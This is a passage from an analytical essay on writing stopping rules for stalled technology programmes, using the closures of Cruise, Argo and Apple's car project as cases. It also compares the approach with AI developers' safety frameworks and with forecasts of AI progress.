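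Apple's reasons for ending its car project are harder to establish because it never announced a car. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the company had ended the decade-long project and would move many of the roughly 2,000 staff to other work. It also reported that Apple had first wanted a car without a steering wheel, then lowered its aim to driver assistance and postponed the launch to 2028, while executives worried about profit margins. The reduced plans suggest that full autonomy was proving difficult. But Apple also had to become a car manufacturer, and it never ran a public service whose reliability outsiders could track.

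Cruise's closure had at least four causes, beginning with a reliability failure. Koopman and Widen describe how, in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi braked hard, struck a pedestrian and stopped, but then lost track of her and dragged her as it pulled to the side of the road. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the next month and changed how the software responds after a collision, so the company at least believed it could fix this particular failure quickly.

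Cruise's management made the damage far worse. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and resources it would take to expand.

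Regulators intervened more than a year before the financial decision. Cruise might have survived a similar crash if it had reported everything immediately, or if its owner had been willing to pay for a longer recovery. The case also shows why the fallback in the worked example is uncertain. Cruise was trying to expand, and it lost the service it already had because of one crash and the company's response to it.

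Waymo kept developing the same broad kind of technology through the same years and now has a far larger fleet. Its progress is good evidence that the technology had not reached its ceiling when Argo closed in 2022. It doesn't show that Ford chose badly, since Waymo's owner could afford to wait much longer for a profit.

### Writing the stopping rule in advance

A team that defines failure only after seeing its results can nearly always find a reason to continue. Suppose a programme has stalled, and its managers check for progress every month using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the monthly results are independent, there is a 46% chance that the test will wrongly show progress at least once in a year. A manager who has spent several years on the project will be tempted to treat that month as the turning point.

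A written rule prevents this by fixing the measure, the conditions, the amount of testing and the consequence before the results arrive. For example, the taxi company might commit to stop expanding and spend the remaining budget on other methods if two successive repair periods fail to reduce dangerous interventions in the city centre by a quarter, measured on the same mixture of streets. The rule should also state the conditions for resuming expansion. If failures are already too rare to count, the rule can't rely on a trend and should limit the fleet to the size the evidence supports.

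The rule has to guard against changes in the target as well as in the interpretation. Under the National Research Council's proposals, a programme could relax a reliability requirement only with approval from its service's senior acquisition authority or someone higher, after considering the effect on missions and lifetime costs. Panels that include users, testers and people from outside the service would review the original requirement and the test plan. The contractor would have to hand over all its test data, since an outside panel can't enforce a rule with figures the programme has selected.

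The same division of work would suit a driverless-car company. Its engineers can propose the rule, because they know what the tests can detect, but the person who applies it should not depend on the project for a budget or a promotion. A board committee could apply it to risks that fall mainly on the company. The board answers to shareholders, though, which makes the committee a poor judge of risks to outsiders, so a regulator should have the power to apply the rule to those. California's regulator used a similar power when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. The regulator needs people who understand reliability statistics, and the National Research Council found that even the Pentagon had too few.

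A fixed rule may end a programme just before a breakthrough, or reject a good system because of an unlucky test. Allowing exceptions mostly addresses these risks, if someone outside the programme grants each exception and publishes the reason. An exception would be easy to defend if a new method had fixed 60% of the archived failures, but not if the reason were the money already spent.

Developers of the most advanced AI models have written related rules, aimed at catastrophic misuse and loss of control rather than everyday failures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities. If the safeguards don't become good enough, the model should stay unreleased. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk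 system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

Anthropic moved in a similar direction. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, in February 2026, no longer commits it to pausing regardless of what competitors do. The argument for making a pause depend on competitors is that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. But this condition weakens the rule when a developer will be most tempted to break it.

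Under OpenAI's framework, the company assesses whether safeguards are adequate when it decides on a release. The framework sets no rate at which they must improve and no date after which the company must try something else, so it does not define a stall. The larger difference from the defence proposals is that each company writes its own policy, judges its own compliance and can revise the text.

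### How likely a stall is

Koopman thinks the heavy tail of rare driving situations will probably not be solved "in the foreseeable future". There are too many possible surprises, including unusual combinations of ordinary things, and new ones keep appearing. A company only has to handle enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk, but Koopman thinks even that is easily a decade away, if anyone can do it. He regards the industry's reliance on remote assistants as an admission that cars still need human help.

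Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

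Some of the misses were very large. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. METR measures the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

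Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, while others have been too cautious or too optimistic. Epoch AI examined a set of predictions for 2025 and found that the median was about right on most of the tests. It was almost exact for FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The best-known mistakes about self-driving cars were too optimistic, such as Ford's expectation of Level 4 cars by 2021.

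Todd's evidence is about ability, and most of it is far from the reliability a safety engineer needs. Raising a test score from 32% to 94% cuts the failure rate from 68% to 6%, about elevenfold. Reaching 99.9% would take another sixtyfold reduction. A mathematician can also try a problem many times and keep the one proof that works, whereas a self-driving car has to handle each junction correctly the first time. The length of task that a system completes 80% of the time is a more relevant measure, but a one-in-five failure rate is still far too high for unattended work with serious consequences.

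Still, Todd's review is a good reason to distrust anyone confident that progress will stop. He and Koopman also address somewhat different questions. Koopman doubts that companies can get through the tail of rare cases by collecting and fixing them, which bears on whether to continue the same work. Todd's record shows how quickly new models from across the AI industry can exceed expectations, which bears on whether a better method will appear. A company's retraining programme could stall for years and then be made obsolete by someone else's model.

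### What a plan needs in either case

If Koopman is right, the restricted service has to pay for itself indefinitely. Its budget must cover remote assistants, road monitoring and retraining as streets and vehicles change, without counting on income from the city centre. The company should avoid loans or contracts that assume expansion by a certain date, since a missed deadline would put pressure on managers to relax the target. The company should also set a condition for closing the service, because a system that has stopped improving can still get worse as its surroundings change.

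If progress continues as fast as Todd's review suggests, the main danger is being tied to an outdated method, for example by a ten-year exclusive contract for today's model. The company should keep the sensor recordings from every serious failure and hold some back from training, so that it can test a new model on them within days. It should also design the car so that engineers can replace the perception system or planner without rebuilding the independent brake.

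These preparations cost much less than full development. Suppose a small team that tests new methods on the archived failures costs 2 a year. If it finds one that works, the company gains 56, which is the extra 70 minus the 14 it still has to spend on development. The team pays for itself if its chance of finding such a method is above about 4% a year. A company that was right not to spend 14 on another round with a 10% chance of success could still be right to fund this team.

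The plan must also allow time and money for proving the new method safe. A better model may arrive within months, but it will have little road evidence of its own, and the company will have to drive it on restricted routes before offering rides in the city centre. The company should therefore keep some test cars and trained safety drivers even while expansion is on hold.
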